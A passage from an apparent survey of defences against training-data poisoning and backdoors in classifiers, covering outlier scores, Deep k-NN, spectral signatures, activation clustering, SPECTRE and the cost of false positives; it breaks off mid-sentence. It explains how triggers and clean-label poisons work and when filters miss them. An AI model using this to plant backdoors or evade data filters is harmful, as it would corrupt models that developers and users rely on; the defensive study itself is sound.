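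With the true class centres and 30% added poison, the certified limit on test error was 10% for dogs and fish, slightly higher than for handwritten 1s and 7s. None of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. Film reviews were much easier to attack, even when the filter used the true centres. That dataset has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most have little to do with whether a review is positive. The extra features enlarge the region the filter permits without moving the two classes further apart.

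The guarantee weakens when the centres are computed from poisoned data, because a shifted centre rotates both the line between the centres and the slab of permitted points. Some poisoned points that the original slab would have excluded now pass. With 30% poison, this raised the error in classifying dogs and fish from 1% to 22%.

The bound assumes that clean outliers matter little and that training and test data are alike. Computing it requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee about a deployed model. It can cover a linear last layer on a fixed encoder, but not neural networks trained end to end, whose loss has a more complicated shape. It also helps little against an attack on one chosen input, because a model can misclassify that input and still keep its test error below a limit of, for example, 10%.

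In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later explained why some datasets are much safer than others. They ran four attacks with 3% poison and no filter. The strongest attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on 1s and 7s, by about 9 on dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on the Enron spam dataset. For classes that follow normal distributions, they proved that a linear classifier can resist every attack if the classes are far apart, each class varies little and the region open to poisons is small. A filter helps by shrinking that region. The distance between the classes and the variation within them depend on the features, so a better encoder may protect a model as much as a stricter cut-off.

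### Comparing new data with a trusted sample

Paudice and colleagues avoided the problem of poisoned centres and neighbours by assuming that someone had checked a small part of the data. They split the trusted examples by class and scored each new example by its distance to trusted examples with the same label. They set the cut-off from the trusted scores, for example at their 99th percentile, so they did not have to guess the poison rate.

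The tests used linear classifiers for spam and for handwritten 1s and 7s, with word and pixel features and no encoder. The spam classifier had 200 training emails and 200 trusted ones, and the digit classifier had 800 images of each kind. The attacker placed each poisoned example where it would do the most damage and did not try to avoid detection. The table shows the test error with the cut-off at 99%.

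| Filter | Spam, no poison | Spam, 20% poison | Digits, no poison | Digits, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Nearest of 20 random examples | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

The 20 random examples did almost as well as the full search. The local outlier factor was the best of these scores on spam and the worst on digits, especially with stricter cut-offs. When the cut-off deleted about 10% of genuine digits, the error with 20% poison was 15.5% using the local outlier factor and 7.9% using the fifth-nearest neighbour. Paudice and colleagues suspect that density is hard to estimate with 784 features and so few examples.

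The filter was much less effective against a cruder attack that only flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails. When these poisons made up 20% of the data, the spam error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one that measured distance to the nearest of 20 random examples. The optimised attack did more damage than label flipping without a filter but less with one, because its poisons were so far from the genuine emails. These results are good evidence that distance scores stop attackers who ignore them, but they can't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who designs poisons to pass it.

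### Letting the neighbours vote on the label

Deep k-NN uses the labels of an example's neighbours instead of their distances. It finds the example's k nearest neighbours among all training examples and deletes the example if its label is not the most common one among them. In the made-up example with three fish added, the poison is labelled "dog" but its three nearest neighbours are all labelled "fish", so the filter deletes it.

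Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* for poisons whose feature vectors lie near a target from another class, like Shafahi and colleagues' dog photograph. They first trained an encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images, then filtered the new data and continued training on what remained.

Their first test used 16 sets of 50 poisons, each set aimed at one target image. With k set to 5,000, Deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack failed. The centre score removed 395 poisons and 1% of the clean images, and half the attacks still worked. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the centre score because its cut-off was 1% of each class, or about 50 images if the class had CIFAR-10's usual 5,000. It could have removed all 50 poisons in a set only by ranking them above every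 clean image in the class.

The second test used a stronger attack, whose poisons surround the target in feature space instead of all moving onto it. The attacker didn't know the defender's encoder and prepared the poisons on several other networks. The defender continued training on only 500 images, five of which were poisons. The results below cover 102 sets of poisons and eight network designs.

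| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Centre score | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% | 93.4% |
| Random deletion | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |

The centre score did far better here. Its figures fit a cut-off of five images per class of 50, which means the five poisons were nearly always the five images farthest from their class centre. Peri and colleagues call this result surprising. It suggests that how an attacker arranges the poisons can matter as much as the choice of score.

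The choice of k depends on how many poisons are close together in feature space. If there are n, each can have up to n − 1 other poisons with the same label as neighbours, so k should be more than 2n to guarantee that they are outvoted. With five poisons, the share of attacks stopped began to level off at k = 10. A defender doesn't know n, but larger values of k also worked. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. Beyond four times that size, the filter deleted so many clean images that test accuracy fell sharply.

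If the target belongs to a small class, there may be too few genuine examples around the poisons to outvote them. The defence stopped fewer attacks when the target's class was less than 70% as large as the others. Copying that class's images until all classes were the same size restored nearly perfect results.

Peri and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if the poisons don't gather near another class. The poisons in a backdoor attack with correct labels may not gather there. For example, the neighbours of a bird photograph with a pattern in the corner can be other birds, so their vote matches its label.

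### When poisons are too close together

The neighbour score works when poisons are isolated, but an attacker can plant them in a tight group. In the made-up example, if two more poisons lie within 0.1 of P, the distance from P to its second-nearest neighbour drops from 4.2 to at most 0.1. P then has one of the lowest scores in its class instead of the highest.

Beta Poisoning, an attack that Cinà and colleagues published in 2021, produces tight groups of poisoned examples as a side effect. It lowers overall accuracy by mixing two classes so thoroughly that no flat boundary can separate them. The attacker forms a weighted sum of several images from one class, adjusts the weights until the result looks as typical of that class as possible, and gives it the other class's label. Because each poison is a blend of typical images, the poisons all end up near the average of the class those images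 came from and near one another.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, reversed the neighbour score to catch beta poisons. Their first defence flags an image if its average distance to the nearest tenth of the dataset is unusually small. The second flags images that lie very close to the centre of the class they aren't labelled as. It uses that centre because the poisons, which carry the wrong label, don't shift it. The third automatically groups these distances to the other class's centre and flags the closest group, so it needs no cut-off. The fourth, which resembles Deep k-NN, flags an image if the most common label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.

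They tested the defences on handwritten 4s and 6s from MNIST and on images of airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 20%.

| Defence | Precision, digits | Recall, digits | Precision, photographs | Recall, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance to neighbours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small distance to the other class's centre | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Automatic grouping | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
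| Change in the most common label | 54.5% | 100% | 61.9% | 98.0% |

The last defence flagged many clean images, probably because a larger neighbourhood also changes the vote for ordinary images near the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, its precision fell to 39.3%, while the other three kept both precision and recall above 96%.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which images are poisons. The first defence worked perfectly with a cut-off between about 3 and 5, but it missed poisons below that range and flagged clean images above it. A real defender would have to find this range without knowing which images are poisons. The second and third defences also require knowing which class the poisons imitate.

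A poison rate of 20% is also high, which makes a tight group of poisons easier to recognise. But it would be a serious obstacle for Deep k-NN, because k would have to cover about two fifths of the dataset to outvote that many poisons. When there are only two classes, that is most of a class.

Gulciftci and Gursoy leave open whether their defences would work against other attacks, or against an attacker who knows about the defences and spreads the poisons out. A defender could flag both unusually large and unusually small distances, but that would risk flagging more clean data, such as repeated frames from one video, which also lie very close together.

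## Scoring examples by the activations of a model trained on them

An encoder trained on other data may ignore a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, in which case its feature vectors can't reveal the pattern. A network trained on the poisoned data learns to respond to the pattern because it helps predict the poisoned examples' labels. Several defences therefore train a classifier on all the suspect data, take each example's feature vector from the classifier's activations (the numbers its inner layers compute), and look for poisons among those vectors.

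### How training pulls the poisons apart

Suppose a poisoned training image shows an airplane, with one grey pixel added and the label "bird". The wings, tail fin and runway are evidence for "airplane". If they raise the network's score for "airplane" 8 points above its score for "bird", training can fit the false label only if the grey pixel adds more than 8 points to "bird". Genuine birds don't need this boost, so once the network has learned the backdoor, the poisoned images have a large value in a direction of feature space where genuine birds have almost none.

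Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that any features useful for classification will amplify a trigger, because the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) add a second explanation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the rest of the picture. It then performs two almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes it to represent examples from the two tasks similarly.

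The speed at which models learn poisoned images supports the idea that the trigger is easier to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on the poisons than on clean images during the first few epochs (passes through the data). The loss on the poisons fell faster for more effective attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs.

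Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, tested the role of the labels more directly. They trained one network with labels on a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, and another on the same images without labels, using a method that learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of one picture. In the first network the poisoned images formed a cluster of their own, both in an attack with false labels and in the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, while in the second they lay among ordinary pictures of the same kind of object. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the second method also crops and recolours the images heavily, which damages the trigger.

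The latent separability assumption is Qi and colleagues' name for the expectation that poisons and clean examples will form separate groups. They tested it on six standard attacks, each with 150 poisons. The triggers included small patches, faint overlays and patterns that differed from image to image, and one attack used correct labels. In all six, the poisons separated visibly from the clean images. The silhouette score, which compares how close examples lie to their own group and to the other group, ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, where 0 would mean no separation. Qi and colleagues also designed attacks that largely avoid this separation.

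An attack without a trigger can have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, retraining moved the altered frog image back among the other frog images in feature space.

### The trace in the singular values

Tran and colleagues looked for the amplified trigger in how the feature vectors of a class spread out. They subtracted the class average from each vector and found the top singular vector, which is the direction in which the centered vectors spread the most. The first singular value measures how much they spread in that direction. The second and third singular values measure the spread in the next widest directions, each perpendicular to the ones before.

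The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 data that included airplanes labelled as birds, each with one grey pixel added, and cars labelled as cats, each with one brown pixel added. The table shows the singular values for the two attacked classes.

| Images in the class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned airplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
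| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

Including the poisons raises the first value by 35% for birds and 85% for cats. The second and third values are then close to what the first and second were without the poisons, as one would expect if the poisons added a single new direction of spread and moved the old ones down a place. The class averages shift by only about 8% of their length.

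Tran and colleagues took 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones and measured how far each lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. The two groups overlapped when measured on raw pixels but were clearly apart when measured on the network's features. The overlap in pixels is not surprising, as the attacker had changed one pixel out of 1,024 in each poisoned image. Removing outliers in pixel space still failed after the researchers turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger during training.

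The choice of direction also mattered. In the same feature space, vector lengths only partly separated the groups, and a random direction was not enough to separate them either.

### Spectral signatures step by step

The defence that Tran and colleagues built on this observation has six steps.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poisons included.
2. For each class, compute the feature vector f(x) of every example with that label and subtract the class average c.
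3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred vectors.
4. Give each example the score τ(x) = ((f(x) − c) · v)², its squared distance from the average in the direction v.
5. From every class, delete the highest-scoring examples. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

A poisoned example's score can depend heavily on the training in step 1, as the eight made-up dog photographs from the discussion of distance scores show. The poison P was at (5, 3) and the class spread out mostly horizontally, so the top singular vector is almost horizontal. P scores about 0.02, the lowest in the class, while F and G score about 24 and 26. Now suppose that P carries a trigger and that training amplifies it until P is at (5, 19). The top singular vector becomes almost vertical, P scores about 256, and no other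 photograph scores above 10.

Tran and colleagues tested 18 triggers on CIFAR-10. They planted 250 poisons for each trigger and then repeated the experiment with 500.

| Poisons planted per run | Poisons removed over 18 runs | Most left in any run | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.4% | 57 | 74% to 99.8% | 0% to 8.3% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 7 | 90% to 99.9% | 0% to 8.2% |

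The 8% figures come from a pair of classes that a network trained on clean data already confused about 8% of the time. In every run, retraining brought the attack success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of a clean network's, and accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%. Retraining removed the backdoor even in the run where 57 poisons remained. A backdoor works only if the training set contains enough poisons, so a filter can stop it without finding them all.

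The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Tran and colleagues reported features from the layer where it had removed the most poisons on average, a comparison a real defender could not make. When 250 poisons are expected, the method also removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, although only one class contains poisons, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean.

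The method can work even when a class naturally contains different groups, although the two groups of dogs above caused trouble. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and planted poisoned cars in it. The method removed every poison in all eight runs. When they labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most six poisons remained. The trigger evidently created a wider split than the difference between cats and dogs, which this network no longer had to learn.

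### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisons' share of the class, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average feature vectors of the clean examples and the poisons, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The score separates the groups if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

This guarantees that some cut-off has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisons below it.

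Dividing by σ² and taking the square root gives the required distance in standard deviations, √(6/ε). If poisons make up 5% of the class, the averages must be √120 ≈ 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.1%, or five images in a class of 5,000, the distance rises about sevenfold, to √6,000 ≈ 77.

The proof has two parts. First, the top singular vector has to point roughly from the clean examples towards the poisons. The poisons increase the variance in that direction by ε(1 − ε)‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², which must outweigh the variance the class already has in other directions. A few poisons add little variance, even if they are far from the clean examples.

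Second, the groups must not overlap much in that direction. Tran and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most a share ε of any group lies more than 1/√ε standard deviations from its average. That distance is 4.5 standard deviations when ε is 5% and 32 when ε is 0.1%. The inequality holds for distributions of every shape, so it is very conservative. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of examples lie more than 3.3 standard deviations from the average.

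The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the bird experiment seems to have worked without meeting it. If 500 poisoned airplanes in a class of 5,500 moved the class average by 6.2, their average must have been about 68 away from that of the birds. The birds' standard deviation in their widest direction was about 17, so the two averages were roughly four standard deviations apart, while the condition requires eight at that poison rate. Yet no run with 500 poisoned images left more than seven of them in the data.

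Rare poisons are a problem in practice as well as for the proof. With the same figures, 500 poisons at four standard deviations add about 1.3 times the variance that the birds have in their widest direction. Five poisons at that distance would add less than 2% of the birds' variance, so the top singular vector would hardly move and the defender would delete the most unusual birds.

Training might make up for this by pushing rare poisons further out, but a finding by Li and colleagues suggests the reverse. The loss on poisons falls more slowly when there are fewer of them, so the network may learn the trigger less readily. The sample also has to be large enough for its singular vectors to be reliable. Tran and colleagues' finite-sample condition replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires a number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

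### Activation clustering

Activation clustering starts with the same kind of training but divides each class into two groups instead of ranking its examples along a line. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, separate them by class and compress each vector to ten numbers. Then they apply k-means with k = 2, which places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

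K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check in the paper was to train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify the images left out. If the group is clean, the model should mostly assign the images their given labels, but if the group consists of stop signs labelled as speed limits, the model should classify them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images classified as their label by the number classified as the most common other class, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In ten tests with poisoned classes the ratio never exceeded 0.13, and with clean versions of those classes it never fell below 3.5.

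The check is suited to detecting false labels. It could easily miss a clean-label poison, because the new model may still recognize a bird photograph with a pattern in the corner as a bird.

Comparing the sizes of the two groups requires no extra training. When 15% of a class was poisoned, one group usually contained about 15% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, and the most uneven split was 30% to 70%. The silhouette score was less dependable, because two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, below the clean-class maximum of 0.11.

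Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the review attack, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the digits poisoned, k-means on the activations sorted 99.97% of them correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% on raw pixels. Clustering the activations produced no errors on the traffic signs or the reviews. A person could also confirm the result quickly, because the suspect group of speed-limit signs consisted of pictures of stop signs with a yellow note on them, and the main topics in the suspect group of reviews included the signature.

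The method also worked when Chen and colleagues combined 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, sorting 99.9% correctly. They suggest that a poisoned 4 keeps much of its resemblance to other 4s because the network must still distinguish ordinary 4s from ordinary 7s. The network doesn't have to distinguish 7s from 8s once they share a label. This explanation fits false labels well, but it can't account for the clusters of clean-label poisons that Huang and colleagues saw, since those poisons are correctly labelled.

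In all these tests, poisons made up at least about 10% of the attacked class. Like spectral signatures, k-means can separate rarer poisons only if they lie farther from the clean examples. It chooses the split that most reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres. Cutting a normally distributed class in half reduces the variance by about 0.64σ², while splitting off a fraction ε of poisons reduces it by ε(1 − ε) times their squared distance from the clean mean. So k-means favours splitting off the poisons only when they are at least roughly 4 standard deviations away if they make up 5% of the class, or 25 if they make up 0.1%.

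A different problem arises when poisons are very common in a class, because neither the poisoned nor the clean examples are then a clear minority. Tamang (2026) found in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* that both methods failed on CIFAR-10 when poisons made up half of the attacked class.

### SPECTRE and the poisons that the top direction misses

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed how quickly these defences fail as poisons become rarer. They changed one pixel in photographs of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to the 5,000 genuine deer in CIFAR-10. They ran spectral signatures, activation clustering and their own method, SPECTRE, and allowed each to delete 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons. They also gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which of its two groups contained more poison.

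| Poisons planted | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after spectral signatures | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 | 83% | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 | 52% | 0% |

With 125 poisons, spectral signatures deleted 187 clean deer images and no poisons, and the backdoor then worked better. Removing clean images slightly raised the poisons' share of the class, but most of the backdoor's improvement probably came from random variation between training runs.

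The result for 250 poisons is far worse than anything Tran and colleagues reported, although both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks. When Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisons, spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of them. The method's success evidently depends a lot on the trigger, the classes and the details of training.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to the same problem as with the dog P at (5, 3). The poisons are separate from the clean images, but in a direction where the class doesn't vary much, so the top singular vector aligns with some wider, harmless variation instead. SPECTRE removes that variation before looking for outliers.

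It first reduces the 4,096 features to the k widest directions of the class, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. It then estimates the average μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean images alone, without knowing which ones are clean. It starts with the whole class and looks for a kind of spread that would be very unlikely in a normal distribution. It deletes the examples most responsible, recalculates, and repeats until the remaining data look normal enough. These estimates allow it to rescale, or whiten, every feature vector h:

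h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂)

After this step, clean images should vary equally in all directions, so a gap that was hidden in a direction with little variation becomes easy to see. The length of h̃ is the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, calculated as if the poisons were absent.

The last step is a score that combines two simpler ones. The squared length of h̃ counts every direction equally, which works poorly when weak poisons stand out in only a few directions. The squared projection onto the top direction ignores all the others, which works poorly when the poisons stand out in several. SPECTRE uses

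τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, including the poisons, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance of those data in any direction. I is the covariance they would have if the whitening were perfect and there were no poisons. Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary too much. When α = 0, all directions count equally, and as α grows, the weight concentrates on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In an attack with 500 poisons, this score missed none of them, while scoring by squared length missed 3 and scoring by the top direction missed 118. In an attack with 62 poisons, squared length missed 22, while this score and the top direction each missed 5.

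The robust covariance estimate helped most when poisons were rare. With 125 one-pixel poisons, the method caught none without whitening, 51 with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening by the robust one. (This was a separate run from the one in the table.) The ordinary covariance is computed from data that includes the poisons, so whitening by it partly hides them.

SPECTRE must also choose k and find the attacked class. If k is too small, the reduced space may leave out the direction of the poisons. If k is too large, the space includes directions in which clean images have extreme values. SPECTRE tries many values of k. For each one, it deletes the top-scoring images, whitens all the images using those that remain, and computes the average score. It keeps the k with the highest average, and takes the class with the highest average to be the attacked one. It identified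 the class correctly for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. Because SPECTRE deletes images only from that class, it deleted 126 clean images in the run with 250 poisons, while the original version of spectral signatures would delete at least 3,500.

SPECTRE also worked against attacks that spread the trace over several directions. In one, the attacker divided 500 poisons into three groups, each with a different altered pixel, then used all three pixels together to attack the trained model. Spectral signatures removed 147 of these poisons and SPECTRE removed 486, which reduced attack success from 99% to zero. In one version of the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, spectral signatures removed only one of the 125 poisons, while SPECTRE removed them all. On the six standard attacks that Qi and colleagues examined, SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poisons.

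SPECTRE missed poisons even in the original paper. It caught at least 118 of 125 one-pixel poisons in each of the nine other pairs of classes. But with 125 three-pixel poisons, it caught only one when the attacker labelled dogs as cats, and none when the attacker labelled deer as cars or frogs as birds. The dog-and-cat backdoor still worked 67% of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the poisons with the clean images before the layer they examined. SPECTRE thus needs the groups to separate in some direction, as the other two methods do, but unlike them it does not need that direction to be the widest.

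### The cost of training twice

All three methods need one complete training run before scoring and normally another after the defender deletes the suspected examples. With the half-hour run assumed earlier for CIFAR-10, the two runs take one GPU-hour, plus a few minutes to compute activations and scores, compared with half an hour without a defence. This is still a tiny fraction of the time needed to retrain once for every image.

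A model trained on the suspect data is of little use for scoring later data, unlike an encoder trained on other data. If the later data contain a new trigger, the old model is unlikely to amplify it because it wasn't trained on it, so the defender must train again on the new data before scoring them.

If activation clustering finds no suspicious group, the defender may keep the first model and skip the second training run. Spectral signatures can't show that the data is clean, because it deletes the same number of examples from every class whether or not any are poisoned. However, the most reliable check for activation clustering requires at least one more training run, to see how a new model classifies the suspect group.

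Chen and colleagues also tried a faster repair. They gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training the existing model on those digits alone. This took 14 epochs, while training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. The error on test data that included triggered digits fell from about a third to below 2%. This repair requires the defender to find the poisons and know their true classes, and it can't help with clean-label poisons, whose labels are already correct.

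Training a small classifier a second time adds only half an hour, but a second run would double the largest item in the budget of a developer whose main training run occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks. The developer could compute the features with a smaller model trained on the same data, but the poisoned examples would separate from the clean ones only if the smaller model also learned the trigger.

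## Choosing how much to remove and measuring the result

An outlier score only ranks the training examples, so the defender still has to decide how many of the highest-scoring ones to remove. The best number depends on how many examples are poisoned, which only the attacker knows.

### Setting a cut-off without knowing the poison rate

Suppose a defender always deletes the 2% of examples with the highest outlier scores. If poisons make up 5% of the data, even a perfect ranking leaves three fifths of them in the training set. If they make up 0.01%, at least 199 of every 200 deleted examples are clean. In general, if the defender deletes a share q of the data and the poison rate is p, recall is at most q/p when p is larger than q, and precision is at most p/q when p is smaller.

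A researcher who planted the poisons can try several cut-offs and see which works best, but a real defender can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger or the target. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), which filters image-caption pairs, calls choosing the number to remove "a challenging question". In its tests, removing 1% of the pairs was enough to stop a backdoor triggered by a small patch, but stopping the other triggers as well required removing 5%.

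Cut-offs based on cluster size also depend on the poison rate. Tamang's version of activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. In a set of small chest X-rays with a 10% poison rate, poisons made up 28% of the attacked class. The method flagged at least 466 of the 471 poisons in each of five runs and no clean images. On CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the data, the same poison rate made half of the attacked class poison. The method flagged nothing in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The 35% limit probably explains this, but Tamang did not check whether the two groups would have separated the poisons from the clean images.

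Deleting the same share of every class also wastes deletions on classes that contain no poisons. In one run on the X-rays, 235 of the 4,708 images were poisons, all in the smaller of the two classes. Tamang ranked the images within each class by their spectral score and looked at the top 235 overall. About 73 were poisons, a recall of 31%. Even a perfect ranking could hardly have done better, because the top 5% of each class comes to about 72 images from the attacked class and 163 from the other. SPECTRE avoids this waste by first working out which class the attacker chose.

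A cut-off set using a trusted sample, like the one Paudice and colleagues used, can hold the false positive rate at about 1% regardless of the poison rate, but the poison rate still determines what fraction of the deleted data is poison.

### How much of the deleted data is poison

With recall r, false positive rate f and poison rate p, the precision of a filter is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

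The table applies this to two made-up cases.

| | 500 poisons in 50,000 examples | 100 poisons in 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Poisons deleted | 475 | 95 |
| Clean examples deleted | 495 | 49,995 |
| Precision | 49% | 0.19% |

About half of the deleted examples are poisons in the first case, but only about one in 500 in the second, although recall is the same. The second case has about 500 times as many clean examples deleted per poison, because poisons are a hundred times rarer and the false positive rate is five times higher.

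The numbers in the second case are realistic. Han and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web dataset of captioned images, by buying expired domains. *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger, sets the cut-off to flag 5% of normal samples and describes that rate as acceptable in practice.

The filter would reach a precision of one half in the second case only if it deleted no more than 95 of the 999,900 clean examples, a false positive rate of just under 0.01%. Only about one clean example in 10,500 would score above that cut-off, so a trusted sample would have to be very large to locate it.

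The defender could have people check the flagged examples before deleting them. In the study of 48 professional annotators mentioned earlier, from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the annotators wrongly rejected 9% of clean images and missed 11% of the poisons that had both a false label and altered features. At those rates, checking the 50,090 flagged examples would reduce the deletions to about 85 poisons and 4,600 clean examples, so 98% of the deleted examples would still be clean. If the poisons had correct labels, the annotators would miss over 86% of them and put at least 80 of the 95 back into the training set. The real figures could be worse, because the flagged clean images are the ones that have unusual features in the encoder's output.

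### Whose data a filter deletes

A filter deletes the clean examples with high scores, which include rare but genuine ones. This can do more harm than losing a random 5% of a million clean examples, which would matter little. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) studied examples that image classifiers memorise, meaning that a model tends to get them right only if it has trained on them. These were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled examples, and removing them lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

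*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how a poisoning defence affects rare groups in two image datasets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and its rarest group is water birds on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model classifies as blond or not blond, and its rarest group is blond men.

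The defence was EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. Every few epochs, EPIC chooses a set of central examples in each class and assigns every other example to the nearest one. It then deletes any central example that has no others assigned to it. EPIC measures distances between gradients instead of feature vectors, but it also treats isolated examples as suspicious.

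EPIC deleted images from the rarest group about as fast as it deleted poisons, so by the time it had removed most of the poisons, it had removed most of that group too. It deleted far fewer images from the common groups. To see how much this mattered, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran one version that never deleted images from rare groups and another that deleted them as early as possible. They measured worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst.

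| Dataset and attack | Rare groups spared | Ordinary EPIC | Rare groups deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
| Waterbirds, attack on single images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 95.8% throughout, so a defender who checked only that figure would have missed the damage. Each figure averages only three runs, and on Waterbirds the variation between runs was often as large as the difference between the first two columns, so the CelebA result is the most convincing. Sparing the rare faces in CelebA also barely reduced protection, as the backdoor still worked only 0.3% of the time. But it required knowing which faces belonged to the rare group, and most datasets don't include that information.

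Another of their experiments is closer to outlier detection in feature space. GEORGE, a method for helping rare groups, trains a model, clusters each class by its feature vectors and gives more weight to small clusters. On Waterbirds with a backdoor, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisons and 93.4% of the water birds on land, but only 12.5% of the common groups. Deleting this cluster as suspicious would have removed nearly all the water birds on land along with the poisons.

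Treating unusual examples as valuable can be just as harmful. Just Train Twice, a method that repeats the images a first model got wrong, also repeated nearly all the poisons in CelebA. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the poisons out of the repeated images.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that certain poisons with false labels are likely to have a higher training loss than the examples in any genuine group. A method that repeats high-loss examples would therefore repeat these poisons first. A filter that deletes high-loss examples would also start with the poisons, as the defender wants, but it would again need a well-chosen cut-off to stop before reaching the rare group.

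### Scoring against 22 verified examples

Han and colleagues' defence, SAGE, avoids guessing the poison rate by comparing each image with examples that someone has already checked. For CIFAR-10 they used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. The score of an image x is

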